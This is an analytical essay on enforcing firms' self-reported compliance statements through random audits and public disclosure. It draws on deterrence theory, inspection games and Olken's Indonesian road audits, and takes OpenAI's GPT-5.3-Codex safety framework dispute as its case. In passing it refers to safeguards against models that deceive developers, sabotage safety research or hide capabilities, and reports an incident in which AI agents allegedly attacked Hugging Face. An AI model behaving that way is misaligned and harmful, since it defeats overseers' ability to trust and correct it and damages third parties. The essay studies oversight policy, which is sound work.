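# Random audits and public disclosure as ways to enforce self-reported compliance statements

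## What a compliance statement is and how it can be checked

A compliance statement is a firm's own published or filed claim that it meets a rule or follows its own stated policy. Regulators rely on such statements in many fields: listed companies publish accounts, factories report the toxic chemicals they release, hospitals in some US states report their own medical errors, and the largest AI developers now publish what they do about catastrophic risk. The firm that writes the statement usually also holds most of the evidence that would show it to be false. An enforcer can use public disclosure, publishing the statement and relying on readers (the press, customers, researchers, rivals, staff) to find and punish falsehood. Or it can use an audit, sending someone to compare the statement with evidence that the public never sees. An enforcer that cannot audit everything may use random audits,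 choosing what to examine by lot.

### A case from February 2026

AI developers are an unusual case because they write both the policy and the statement about whether they complied with it. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, and what safeguards it applies in response. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. A developer's safety documentation consists of its framework, reports on particular models, risk reports, and compliance statements.

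On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, along with a safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). This was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, a rating that triggers extra safeguards under the company's framework. Within five days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported both sides. The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

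OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance". It had already written in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It explained there that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

Readers outside the company could confirm a fair amount of this. They could compare the framework with the system card, see the rating, and judge the wording for themselves. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did so and thought the wording was perfectly clear. Readers could also see OpenAI's own admissions that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies, and that its monitoring of internal use was not yet good enough to support a formal report on the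 risks of internal deployment.

Outsiders could not check other claims. OpenAI cited internal experts' judgment that the model lacked autonomy, and it wrote that its monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools. Nobody outside the company could examine the judgments or the logs. The card's section on cyber safeguards summarizes a longer internal report, which OpenAI withheld partly because some details could help attackers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts were still asking whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

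### Accuracy, compliance and adequacy

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex mixed up three questions: whether OpenAI's statement was accurate, whether OpenAI complied with its framework, and whether the framework requires enough of a developer that follows it.

Whether a compliance statement is accurate is a separate question from whether the firm followed its policy or whether the firm is safe. A firm that breaks its policy and admits it has made an accurate statement but is out of compliance. A firm that fully follows a weak policy, and says so, is accurate and compliant but may still be dangerous. A firm can also comply and still lie in its statement, for instance by exaggerating the hours it spent on testing when the policy sets no minimum.

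California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state law known as SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own published framework and separately forbids it to make materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. A large frontier developer is a developer of models trained with more than 10^26 operations that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before (The National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an inaccurate statement is not always unlawful. The developer largely decides what makes a framework adequate, because the law lists ten topics to cover but lets the developer set its own danger thresholds. Tyler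 Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, summed up the duty as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

Researchers who write about AI audits make similar distinctions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are enough to contain the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or organisation.

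Public disclosure and random audits compete mainly as ways to check whether a compliance statement is accurate. Checking accuracy will often expose noncompliance too, since "we complied" is false only if the firm did not comply. It shows little about whether the standard was worth complying with, and it only works if the standard is clear enough to tell whether the firm broke it. An auditor with access to every log at OpenAI would still have had to decide what the disputed sentence in the Preparedness Framework meant before calling the company's statement true or false.

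### What readers have to do

For public disclosure to work, someone must read the statement, notice that it is false, be believed, and penalize the firm. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) examined eight American disclosure systems and described a similar chain, called an action cycle. Users must notice the new information, consider it and act on it, and the firm must then notice what users did and respond. The chain delivers results "assuming that information is accurate". An enforcer that relies on publicity to keep statements accurate cannot assume this, so its readers must also detect the false statements.

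The later links can fail as well. Lindstedt and Naurin (2005), in *Transparency and Corruption*, separate transparency (the information is available) from publicity (it has spread and people have taken it in) and from accountability (someone imposes a sanction). They model an official who takes a bribe when

B > P × C,

where B is the benefit of the corrupt act, P the probability of being held accountable and C the cost if that happens. Transparency can raise P, but only if the information spreads and somebody has the power to punish. Across 107 countries they found that a free press went with markedly less corruption where elections were free and the population well educated, and had little effect where neither was true. This is a comparison between countries, with corruption measured by subjective indexes, so it cannot settle what causes what. It does fit the idea that available information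 achieves little by itself.

Outside readers of compliance statements are best at spotting gaps and contradictions. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish. Anyone with a browser can look for a missing document. The same group runs a public dashboard of changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them (The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Claims about what happened inside a company are much harder to check, because readers have nothing to compare them with unless an employee talks. Outside readers also often depend on someone else to impose a penalty. When Nolan asked the California attorney general's office about the February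 accusation, it would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### What auditors have to do

In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. For an audit to expose a false statement, someone must select the firm or the claim, the firm must give access, and the auditor must find the falsehood and report it.

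The chance of catching a false statement in a given period is the audit probability multiplied by the detection rate. The audit probability is the chance that a given statement is audited in that period, and the detection rate is the chance that an audit exposes a false statement it examines. If an enforcer audits one statement in ten and its auditors expose half of the false ones they examine, a false statement has a 5% chance of being caught. Under Lindstedt and Naurin's inequality, the loss from exposure would then have to be more than twenty times the gain from lying to deter lying.

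Enforcers select in different ways:

- **Random audit:** the enforcer chooses by lot, either among firms or among the claims in a firm's documents.
- **Targeted audit:** suspicion, a bad record or high risk triggers the check.
- **Universal audit:** the enforcer, or an auditor whom the law requires the firm to hire, checks every covered firm at fixed intervals, such as once a year.

When there are few firms, it makes more sense to pick claims at random than to pick firms. Only 12 companies had published an AI safety framework by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. An auditor could number the factual claims in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card and pick ten at random. One might be OpenAI's claim that outside testers spent 2,151 hours probing the boundaries of a safety filter and submitted 279 reports. The auditor would ask for the time records and the reports. OpenAI could not know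 in advance which claims would be picked, so it would have a reason to get all of them right. Random selection also gives the enforcer an unbiased estimate of how often claims fail the check, which audits prompted by suspicion cannot do.

Targeted audits should find more per visit when the suspicion is well founded, but they miss firms that hide their failures well. A subpoena after an accident works in roughly this way. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI in September 2026 while investigating an incident in which the company's AI agents had attacked another firm, Hugging Face (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Illinois has chosen universal audits, and will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to the National Law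 Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Random audits have had less attention in this field. Homewood and colleagues list ad hoc reviews, fixed intervals and reviews prompted by events as the options for timing a review.

How often audits detect false statements depends largely on what the reviewer can see. Homewood and colleagues sort this information into structural (such as organisation charts), procedural (such as internal reports), operational (such as staff interviews) and technical (such as code and monitoring systems). A reviewer who sees only structural information will learn how the company intends to govern itself but little about whether it does. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, so even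 auditing every statement would miss some lies.

Firms can also resist being checked. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California Attorney General Bonta filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

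Auditors also need to be checked, particularly when the audited firm pays them. One way is a backcheck, in which a second party repeats an auditor's work unannounced. Brundage and colleagues want a standing "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation.

### Publishing a statement and publishing a finding

The word "transparency" covers two practices that need separate names. An enforcer may publish what a firm wrote about itself or what an inspector or auditor found at the firm. A publicised finding is a violation that an inspector or auditor has established and made public.

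Fung and colleagues give examples of disclosure that can be checked and disclosure that is hard to check. Since 1997, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist covering items such as rodent droppings and hand washing. Diners use the grades, and early research found that hygiene improved. Several US states required hospitals to disclose their own medical errors. Those schemes disappointed, partly because few people are present when an error happens and even the patient may not know of it, which made accurate disclosure very hard to enforce.

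Diners didn't have to rely on the restaurant's word, because an inspector had already checked the kitchen. The success of the grades is therefore evidence that inspection and publicity work together, but weak evidence that readers can keep a firm's own statements honest. Under the Illinois law, which combines the two practices, the developer publishes its framework and later has to post a summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted audit report.

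### The case for each

Once a compliance statement is online, more people can read it at no cost to the enforcer. The Midas Project challenged OpenAI within days, without any work by a state inspector. Public scrutiny can also continue after an auditor would have left, because a journalist can return to an old claim whenever an accident casts doubt on it. Jeremy Bentham, whom Lindstedt and Naurin quote, thought no restraint on officials was more constant than "the superintendence of the public". Firms also find it harder to influence the public than an auditor. A firm may be able to charm or wear down one auditor, but it can hardly do the same with every rival, customer, academic and former employee who might gain by exposing a lie, especially since it never learns who is reading or what they know.

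Audits can check evidence that the public cannot see. Brundage and colleagues point out that many details of AI safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Stricter publication rules would not solve this, because publishing OpenAI's full report on its cyber safeguards would inform attackers as well as critics. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and security details but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years, so an auditor could still read it. Random selection also makes a dull claim that no journalist would investigate as likely to be audited as a scandalous one. An enforcer can use both audits and public disclosure. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend roughly that in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* under the slogan "trust but verify", with companies publishing information about their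 systems and independent parties verifying their safety claims.

The usual objection to audits is that they take money, management time and scarce experts. Audits that give more confidence cost more, and an enforcer with a small budget may do so few that firms ignore the risk of being audited. An earlier version of SB 53 included yearly third-party audits, but the legislature passed the law without them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the audits were timed to let a young auditing industry grow.

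## When theory says publicity deters false statements and when it does not

Lindstedt and Naurin's inequality for a corrupt official has the same form as the standard economic account of deterrence, set out in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). A person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere, so the decision depends on the gain, the chance of conviction and the punishment. Becker meant this to cover white-collar offences such as tax evasion as well as robbery. It also fits a firm deciding whether to publish a false compliance statement, except that either the public or an auditor might catch the lie.

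### What it takes to make lying unprofitable

Let G be what the firm gains by publishing a false statement instead of a true one. Lying does not pay if

[s + (1 − s) × p × d] × (F + R) ≥ G,

where s is the chance that the public exposes the lie, p the audit probability, d the detection rate, F the fine and R the reputational loss. The square bracket is the total chance of exposure. Either readers expose the lie, or they miss it (with probability 1 − s) and an auditor both selects the statement and finds the falsehood.

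In an illustrative case, a firm gains $10 million from a false statement, exposure brings a $1 million fine and a $40 million reputational loss, and auditors expose 80% of the false statements they examine. Exposure costs the firm $41 million, so lying stops paying once the total chance of exposure reaches 10/41, or about 24%. If readers alone expose false statements at that rate, the enforcer needs no audits. If readers expose only 5% of them, publicity costs a liar about $2 million on average, and the enforcer must audit about 26% of statements to deter lying. If the reputational loss is only $4 million, exposure costs $5 million, which is less than the gain, so no audit rate can deter lying even if every false statement is caught.

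The table gives the approximate audit probability needed for other combinations, keeping the gain, fine and detection rate the same.

| Chance that readers expose the lie | Reputational loss of 4 | Reputational loss of 20 | Reputational loss of 40 | Reputational loss of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no rate suffices | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 5% | no rate suffices | 56% | 26% | 10% |
| 15% | no rate suffices | 48% | 14% | none needed |
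| 25% | no rate suffices | 38% | none needed | none needed |

Audits and public scrutiny can substitute for each other in catching lies, but they complement each other in punishing them. The audits in the example deter lying because the public hears about the findings. Nearly all of the penalty is reputational, so an auditor who reported confidentially to the regulator alone would expose the firm only to the $1 million fine, which would deter no one.

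The example also overstates how well publicity deters lying, because it treats the reputational loss as the same whoever exposes the lie. When a watchdog accuses a firm, the firm can dispute the accusation, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex, and many customers will not know whom to believe. A publicised finding from an auditor who has seen the evidence is harder to dismiss. If an accusation by readers caused a reputational loss of 10 and an auditor's finding still caused a loss of 40, publicity alone would have to expose 91% of false statements to deter lying. If readers exposed 5%, the enforcer would need to audit about 30% of all statements.

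An enforcer can raise the fine instead of auditing more. Becker showed that for a risk-neutral offender, one who cares only about averages, only the product of probability and punishment matters. Halving the probability and doubling the penalty deters equally well, and it saves money because catching people costs more than fining them. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies hardly any audits and enormous fines. If readers expose 5% of lies and auditors examine one statement in a hundred, exposure would have to cost the firm about $174 million to deter lying. If only auditors expose lies, it would have to cost $1.25 billion. Courts seem unlikely to impose such a fine for one misleading sentence, and no enforcer controls the part of the cost that comes from lost reputation.

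Whether certainty or severity of punishment deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Becker noted that experienced judges think certainty deters more. In his model, that holds only for offenders who like risk, while a risk-averse firm responds more to the size of the penalty.

### What the inequality assumes

The term (1 − s) × p × d treats the two channels as independent, meaning that auditors are as good at finding the lies that readers missed as those that readers caught. Auditors may be worse at finding the missed lies, if both groups catch the same clumsy ones, or better, if auditors do best on claims about internal logs that no reader can see. The assumption hardly matters when readers expose few lies. If readers expose 5% of lies, the necessary audit probability is 24% if auditors and readers never catch the same lie, and 26% if auditors would catch every lie that readers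 catch.

It matters more if auditors follow the press, because they will then seldom reach the lies that readers missed. Choosing by lot avoids this.

Auditors can also condemn true statements. If they do so in 10% of the cases where they examine one, honest firms also risk punishment, so lying adds less risk and the enforcer in the example has to audit about 29% of statements instead of 26%. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, makes the same point about arms control. Without false alarms, a state complies if its chance of escaping detection is low enough relative to the gain from a violation and the sanction, and with the figures above Avenhaus's formula gives the same threshold of 24%. With false alarms, the chance of escape has to be lower for the state to comply.

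The remaining assumptions are that the firm knows roughly how likely exposure is and that whoever approves the statement bears the loss. Either could be wrong. For example, an executive may collect the benefit of an early product release this year and leave before a lie surfaces, so the firm's R could be large while the executive's is small. But the inequality also leaves out people who dislike lying for its own sake, and a firm with many of them will tell the truth at audit rates too low to deter a firm that only weighs gains and losses.

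### Why honest firms might disclose everything

Besides catching lies, readers can draw conclusions from what a firm leaves out. This is the basis for the best theoretical result in favour of publicity, which economists call unravelling.

Suppose five AI developers monitor 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their internal use of AI systems, and each can publish its true figure or say nothing. If all five say nothing, readers assume the average, 60%, so the developer at 100% does better by publishing. The remaining four now average 50%, so the developer at 80% publishes too. That lowers the average of the remaining three to 40%, and the developer at 60% publishes. The last two average 30%, so the one at 40% publishes. Only the developer at 20% is still silent, and readers can work out its figure from the silence.

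In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. A salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer purchases more. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is the worst news consistent with what he has said. The salesman therefore does best to disclose everything relevant, even without a regulator ordering it, because hiding the unflattering parts would look worse.

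The salesman in this model may conceal data but "cannot misreport" it. Milgrom suggests this might hold because the buyer can check the claim in a product demonstration or because truth-in-advertising laws forbid lying. An enforcer of compliance statements cannot take this for granted, because accurate reporting is what it is trying to achieve. If a developer that monitors 20% of its internal use can write "100%" at no risk, readers learn nothing from the figure, and a developer that does monitor everything has no way to stand out. Unravelling is therefore a poor argument that publicity makes statements true, but a decent one for combining publicity with audits. If audits make false figures rare, readers will be suspicious of firms that stay silent, which will push firms to publish more than the law requires.

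Milgrom's result has two further conditions that AI developers may not meet. First, the buyer must be able to verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know". Second, the buyer must know how much the salesman knows. A developer may have no good test for some danger, as OpenAI had none for long-range autonomy. If it did not disclose this, readers could not tell it from a developer that had tested for the danger and disliked the result. Milgrom mentions uncertainty about the salesman's knowledge as a promising extension but does not work it out.

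The buyer must also be able to take in all the data. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can absorb only some of it, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable items and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item reported. Every reported item is true, but the buyer sees only the best ones. A reader of a long safety report is in much the same position if the developer decides which results go in the summary.

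### When words cost nothing

The opposite case is cheap talk, meaning claims that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a well-informed sender who sends a signal to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They found that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in.

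A standard numerical example shows why. Suppose a firm's true safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Readers want to know the score, and the firm wants them to believe it is 10 points higher than it is. The firm cannot credibly report an exact number, because readers would expect it to add 10 and would subtract that, so it would add more. It can credibly say "below 30" or "above 30". Readers then guess 15 or 65, the midpoint of each range. A firm at exactly 30 wants readers to guess 40, which is 25 points from both guesses, so it has no preference between the two statements. Every other firm prefers the statement that is true of it. If the firm wanted to look 25 or more points safer than it is, readers could learn nothing even from a statement this vague.

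A firm reporting on its own compliance usually wants to look as good as it can, whatever the facts. If some phrase convinced readers that a firm had complied, every firm would use it, so readers would learn nothing from it.

Fully sceptical readers would ignore unverifiable statements, so lying to them would gain nothing. In practice, some customers believe what they read and some firms tell the truth without being forced to, so a firm that lies profits by sounding like an honest one. A false statement can also be worth making when no reader believes it, if filing it satisfies a legal duty.

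Most compliance statements mix claims that readers can verify, such as the publication of a risk assessment, with claims that are cheap talk to everyone but an auditor, such as the coverage of internal monitoring. The predicted effect of publicity therefore varies between claims in the same statement, so a general answer to whether transparency works won't be much use.

### Readers who leave the checking to others

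Even when a claim can be checked, someone has to do the checking. This takes time and skill, and everyone who relies on the statement benefits when one reader exposes a lie, so each reader has a reason to leave the work to the others.

Suppose that checking a statement costs a reader $50,000, and that exposing a lie is worth $100,000 to every reader. A single reader will find checking worthwhile if a lie is likely enough. If several identical readers know there is a lie and decide separately whether to check, each will check with a probability that leaves a 50% chance that nobody else does. With two readers, each checks half the time, and the chance that at least one checks is 75%. With ten readers that chance falls to about 54%, and it approaches 50% as more are added. A bigger audience makes exposure *less* likely in this model. If checking costs more than $100,000, nobody checks, even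 though the readers together would gain far more than the cost. Researchers tested for this kind of free-riding in practice in Indonesian villages.

The model leaves out readers who have their own reasons to check statements. A rival may win customers by exposing a lie, a journalist gets a story, and a watchdog such as the Midas Project exists to check such statements. One such reader can do more to expose false statements than many ordinary readers. But these readers choose what to examine for their own reasons, which may differ from the public's. A rival may leave a false statement alone if its own statements could not withstand the same scrutiny.

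Publicity can also backfire because a flattering statement is worth more to the firm when more people read and believe it. Suppose attention doubles, raising the share of lies that readers expose from 5% to 10% and the gain from lying from $10 million to $20 million. Without audits, the expected profit from lying rises from about $8 million to about $16 million. If the reputational loss also doubles, to $80 million, the expected profit still rises, to about $12 million.

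Greater publicity can make lying more attractive without audits, but audits can reverse this effect in the same market. When gain, reputational loss and public exposure all double, the audit probability needed to deter lying falls from about 26% to about 20%, because the firm loses almost twice as much from each lie that an auditor exposes.

### Making honesty cheaper

The enforcer can also reduce the gain from lying. For a firm that has already broken its policy, much of that gain comes from avoiding the punishment that would follow if it admitted the breach. Punishing admitted breaches less severely therefore gives the firm less reason to lie.

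Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a model in which an authority catches offenders only some of the time. They found that self-reporting has two advantages: the authority saves effort because it does not have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a known sanction instead of an uncertain one.

Suppose the authority catches a quarter of those who hide a violation and fines them $40 million, so that hiding costs $10 million on average. It then offers anyone who reports a violation a fine just under $10 million. A violator pays slightly less on average by reporting, but the expected fine for a violation barely changes, so the offer does not encourage more violations. If 20 of 100 firms report violations, the authority audits a quarter of the other 80, or 20 firms instead of 25.

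The effect can be larger in the earlier example. If leniency halves the gain from lying, from 10 to 5, the audit probability needed falls from about 26% to about 9%. But leniency works only because firms that hide violations still risk being caught. If the authority stopped auditing and readers exposed nothing, firms would gain by lying to avoid even a small fine for an admitted violation.

Kaplow and Shavell consider reports to an enforcement authority. Publishing those reports changes the incentive to be honest, because a regulator can offer a lower fine for an admission but can't make customers or journalists treat it leniently. If the public punishes an admitted breach as harshly as a concealed one, publicity makes lying more attractive. The enforcer could receive admissions in confidence, but would then lose the public scrutiny that disclosure was supposed to bring. I think this is a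 reason for compliance rules to treat an admitted breach very differently from a hidden one, whatever the enforcer publishes.

### Why selection should be unpredictable

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party that may cheat. They grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring. The inspected party reacts to the inspector's plan, so the inspector cannot always choose the most suspicious case and expect the other side to keep behaving as before.

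Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket inspections in Munich. If inspectors check everyone, all passengers pay and the checks waste money. If the inspectors then stop, nobody pays, and checking becomes worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in the stable outcome inspectors check at random, with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, they would check 5% of passengers, and a passenger would pay €3 on average with or without a ticket.

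In practice, inspections in Munich were less random than that. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. One possible reason, according to Avenhaus, is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could start. An average inspection rate of 5% does little to deter passengers who can tell when an inspection is about to happen.

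*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) found the same problem among vendors selling hake, a fish, during a ban. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often where inspectors came frequently and predictably as under any other inspection schedule. In markets with predictable inspections, freezing the fish, another way around the ban, rose from 7.2% to 10% over the month. Vendors had apparently learned from the frequent visits when to expect the next one.

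Surprise matters in audits of claims about current practice, because a developer that knows the date in advance can extend its monitoring to every team just for the week of the audit. It matters less for claims about the past, provided the developer cannot rewrite its records. Even then, the developer should not know which claims an auditor will pick until it has written the statement.

In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), Bernhard von Stengel models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. Once the inspections run out, the inspected party violates freely. If there is one inspection for four quarters and the penalty for a caught violation is twice the gain from violating, the best plan gives each of the first three quarters a one-in-six chance of inspection and the last quarter a one-in-two chance. Equal chances would too often use up the inspection early. A regulator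 that announces in March that it has finished its only audit of the year tells firms that they can violate without being caught until December.

### An auditor that expects honesty

If audits work so well that every firm tells the truth, the auditor finds nothing, but the audits still cost money. A finance ministry will question the expense, and cutting the audits will look harmless until firms notice and start lying again. The Munich treasurer's complaint shows this temptation, because judging inspectors by the fines they collect counts every passenger they persuade to buy a ticket as a failure.

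This is a commitment problem. The enforcer wants firms to believe that it will keep auditing, but once they believe it and report honestly, it would prefer to stop. Without a way to bind itself, the enforcer audits only if it expects to find enough lies. If an audit costs $0.5 million, exposing a lie is worth $5 million to the enforcer and auditors catch 80% of the lies they examine, then auditing pays for itself only if at least one statement in eight is false. In the stable outcome, about one statement in eight would be false, because the enforcer would stop auditing if there were fewer lies.

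The remedy, called inspector leadership, is for the inspector to announce an inspection probability and commit to it before the inspected party acts. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, the committed inspector uses the same probability as the uncommitted one, but the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections remain. At that probability, cheating and complying are equally attractive, and any increase would make complying more attractive. Von Stengel describes the commitment as a "roulette wheel" whose odds the other side can verify.

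A public draw could select which compliance statements to audit, with the number of audits fixed by law and the money set aside in advance. The rule would have to stay in force even after years in which audits found no violations. According to *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification, inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. An audit programme that mostly confirms what firms have written may therefore be working as intended, but its auditors may also have stopped looking hard. Few violations would be found in either case, but backchecks of the auditors' work can help distinguish the two.

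Readers also have less reason to check a firm's statements after years in which they have all held up, so journalists and researchers will reasonably spend their time elsewhere. The public's chance of exposing a lie is therefore likely to fall as trust grows, and the public cannot commit, or be required by law, to keep checking.

### When there are only a few firms

An authority with thousands of taxpayers can audit almost any percentage of them. With five developers and one audit a year, each developer has a 20% chance of being audited, which is below the 26% needed in the example. The smallest increase, to two audits a year, raises the chance to 40%. The draw also has to include recently audited firms. If the enforcer audits all five before starting again, the first firm audited knows that it won't be audited again for at least four years.

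Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, study this problem with two agents and an inspector who commits to a plan in advance and can check at most one of them in each period. One audit per period, split evenly between two firms, gives each a 50% chance of inspection. If deterring either firm takes a 76% chance, as in the earlier example with public exposure of 5% and a reputational loss of 15, no random choice between them can deter both in the same period. The inspector may do better by concentrating on one firm or by making future checks depend on past behaviour.

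*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) gives an example in which the principal, the party that hires and inspects the agents, does better by concentrating extra inspections on one agent than by splitting them equally, even when the agents are identical. This is because raising one agent's minimum inspection probability by ten percentage points is worth more than twice as much to the principal as raising it by five. When agents differ in how much they cost to inspect, the best plan may leave some uninspected, so an agent that manages to raise the inspector's costs may escape inspection. That's a worrying incentive in a small industry of rich companies, each of which can afford to answer every request for documents slowly and through lawyers. An enforcer can weaken this incentive by fixing each firm's audit probability in advance and charging the firm for any extra cost its obstruction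 causes.

Publicity can deter false statements more or less effectively when there are only a few firms. Each of five developers gets far more attention than each of five thousand would, and a watchdog can read everything they publish, so false statements should be more likely to be exposed. But customers with few alternatives may stay with a firm they know has lied, which reduces the damage to its business. A scandal at one firm may also damage trust in all of them, which gives rivals a reason not to expose it.

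Randomly selecting claims instead of firms avoids some of these difficulties, because the auditor can visit every developer. A developer that has to falsify several claims to keep its story consistent is also more likely to have at least one false claim selected.

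## Randomised experiments on audits and reporting

Researchers cannot determine from theory alone how often readers or auditors expose false statements in practice, or how people respond when the odds of exposure change. Ordinary enforcement records are poor evidence because inspectors tend to visit firms they suspect, so a higher violation rate among audited firms may simply reflect good targeting. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to audit, since the groups should then differ only by chance. Four such experiments are relevant to self-reported statements. They involved village road builders in Indonesia, importers in Norway, factories in India and taxpayers in Denmark.

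### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared government audits with grassroots scrutiny in 608 villages in Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. The average project cost about $8,900, more than a village government normally spent in a year. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and reported the price and quantity of everything it paid for. The team's report resembles a firm's compliance statement because the people who spent the money also reported how they spent it.

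After the villages had settled their budgets, but before they started building, Olken's team told 283 of them that the government audit agency would definitely audit their project. The others faced the usual audit chance of about 4%. The researchers used a separate lottery to vary public participation. About a third of the villages each received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials accounted for their spending, another third received invitations with anonymous comment forms attached, and the rest received neither.

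To find out what the roads had really cost, engineers dug ten core samples at random points in each one and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked workers about their wages and local suppliers about their prices. Olken then calculated missing spending as

ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost),

which is close to a percentage when the gap is small. If a village reported $10,000 for a road that the engineers valued at $8,000, its missing spending would be about 22%. Some sand blows off the truck even when nobody steals any, so Olken built four short test roads to measure normal losses. The engineers worked separately from the auditors, and nobody told the villagers in advance that they were coming.

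Missing spending on roads averaged 27.7% in the villages without a guaranteed audit and 19.2% in the villages with one. If audits had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. When Olken added culverts, retaining walls and similar works, the averages were 29.1% and 19.9%, and the corresponding probability was about 3%. When he compared villages only within the groups he had used for the lottery, the difference for roads alone shrank to 4.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero, while the difference for the broader measure stayed at 9 points. Audits probably did reduce missing spending, but it is less certain by how much.

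The auditors visited most villages only after the engineers had taken their measurements, and villages that had also had an earlier audit did no better than the rest. The teams were therefore responding to the prospect of an audit, not to an auditor's corrections. They also seem to have spent more on the roads instead of just keeping tidier books, though Olken could not establish this with statistical confidence. Each team's report had to account for the whole grant, so a team that stole money could not file an accurate one.

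Almost a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, but usually in the paperwork. Half the villages kept their expenditure ledgers improperly, 38% broke the rules for tenders and 17% lacked receipts. The auditors rarely had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. In the deterrence inequality, the audit probability was 100%, but the detection rate and the fine were low. Missing spending fell furthest, to about 6%, in audited villages whose heads faced re-election within two years and so had the most to lose from exposure.

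Some teams may also have shifted their misconduct to hiring, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, the project head's relatives were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, a big difference given that on average 30% of the surveyed households had such work. Olken thinks nepotism probably replaced some of the theft, but could not rule out that honest managers hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. A firm that knew which parts of its compliance statement auditors would check could make a similar switch, so auditors have a reason to draw the claims they check from the whole document.

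### What villagers checked and what they left alone

The road teams had to present their accounts at three open meetings, and received the next instalment of the grant only if the meeting approved. In practice, 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, mostly from the village elite. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decided whom to invite. Olken's team therefore sent 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. The comment forms went into sealed boxes, and a member of the research team read a summary aloud at the meeting.

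Invitations raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40%, and villagers returned about 140 completed comment forms per meeting. Meetings became about 50% more likely to discuss a problem that hinted at corruption, but only 3% of meetings took a serious step such as demanding money back, replacing a supplier or asking for an outside audit. The comment forms raised that share by 1.5 percentage points, and invitations alone did not raise it.

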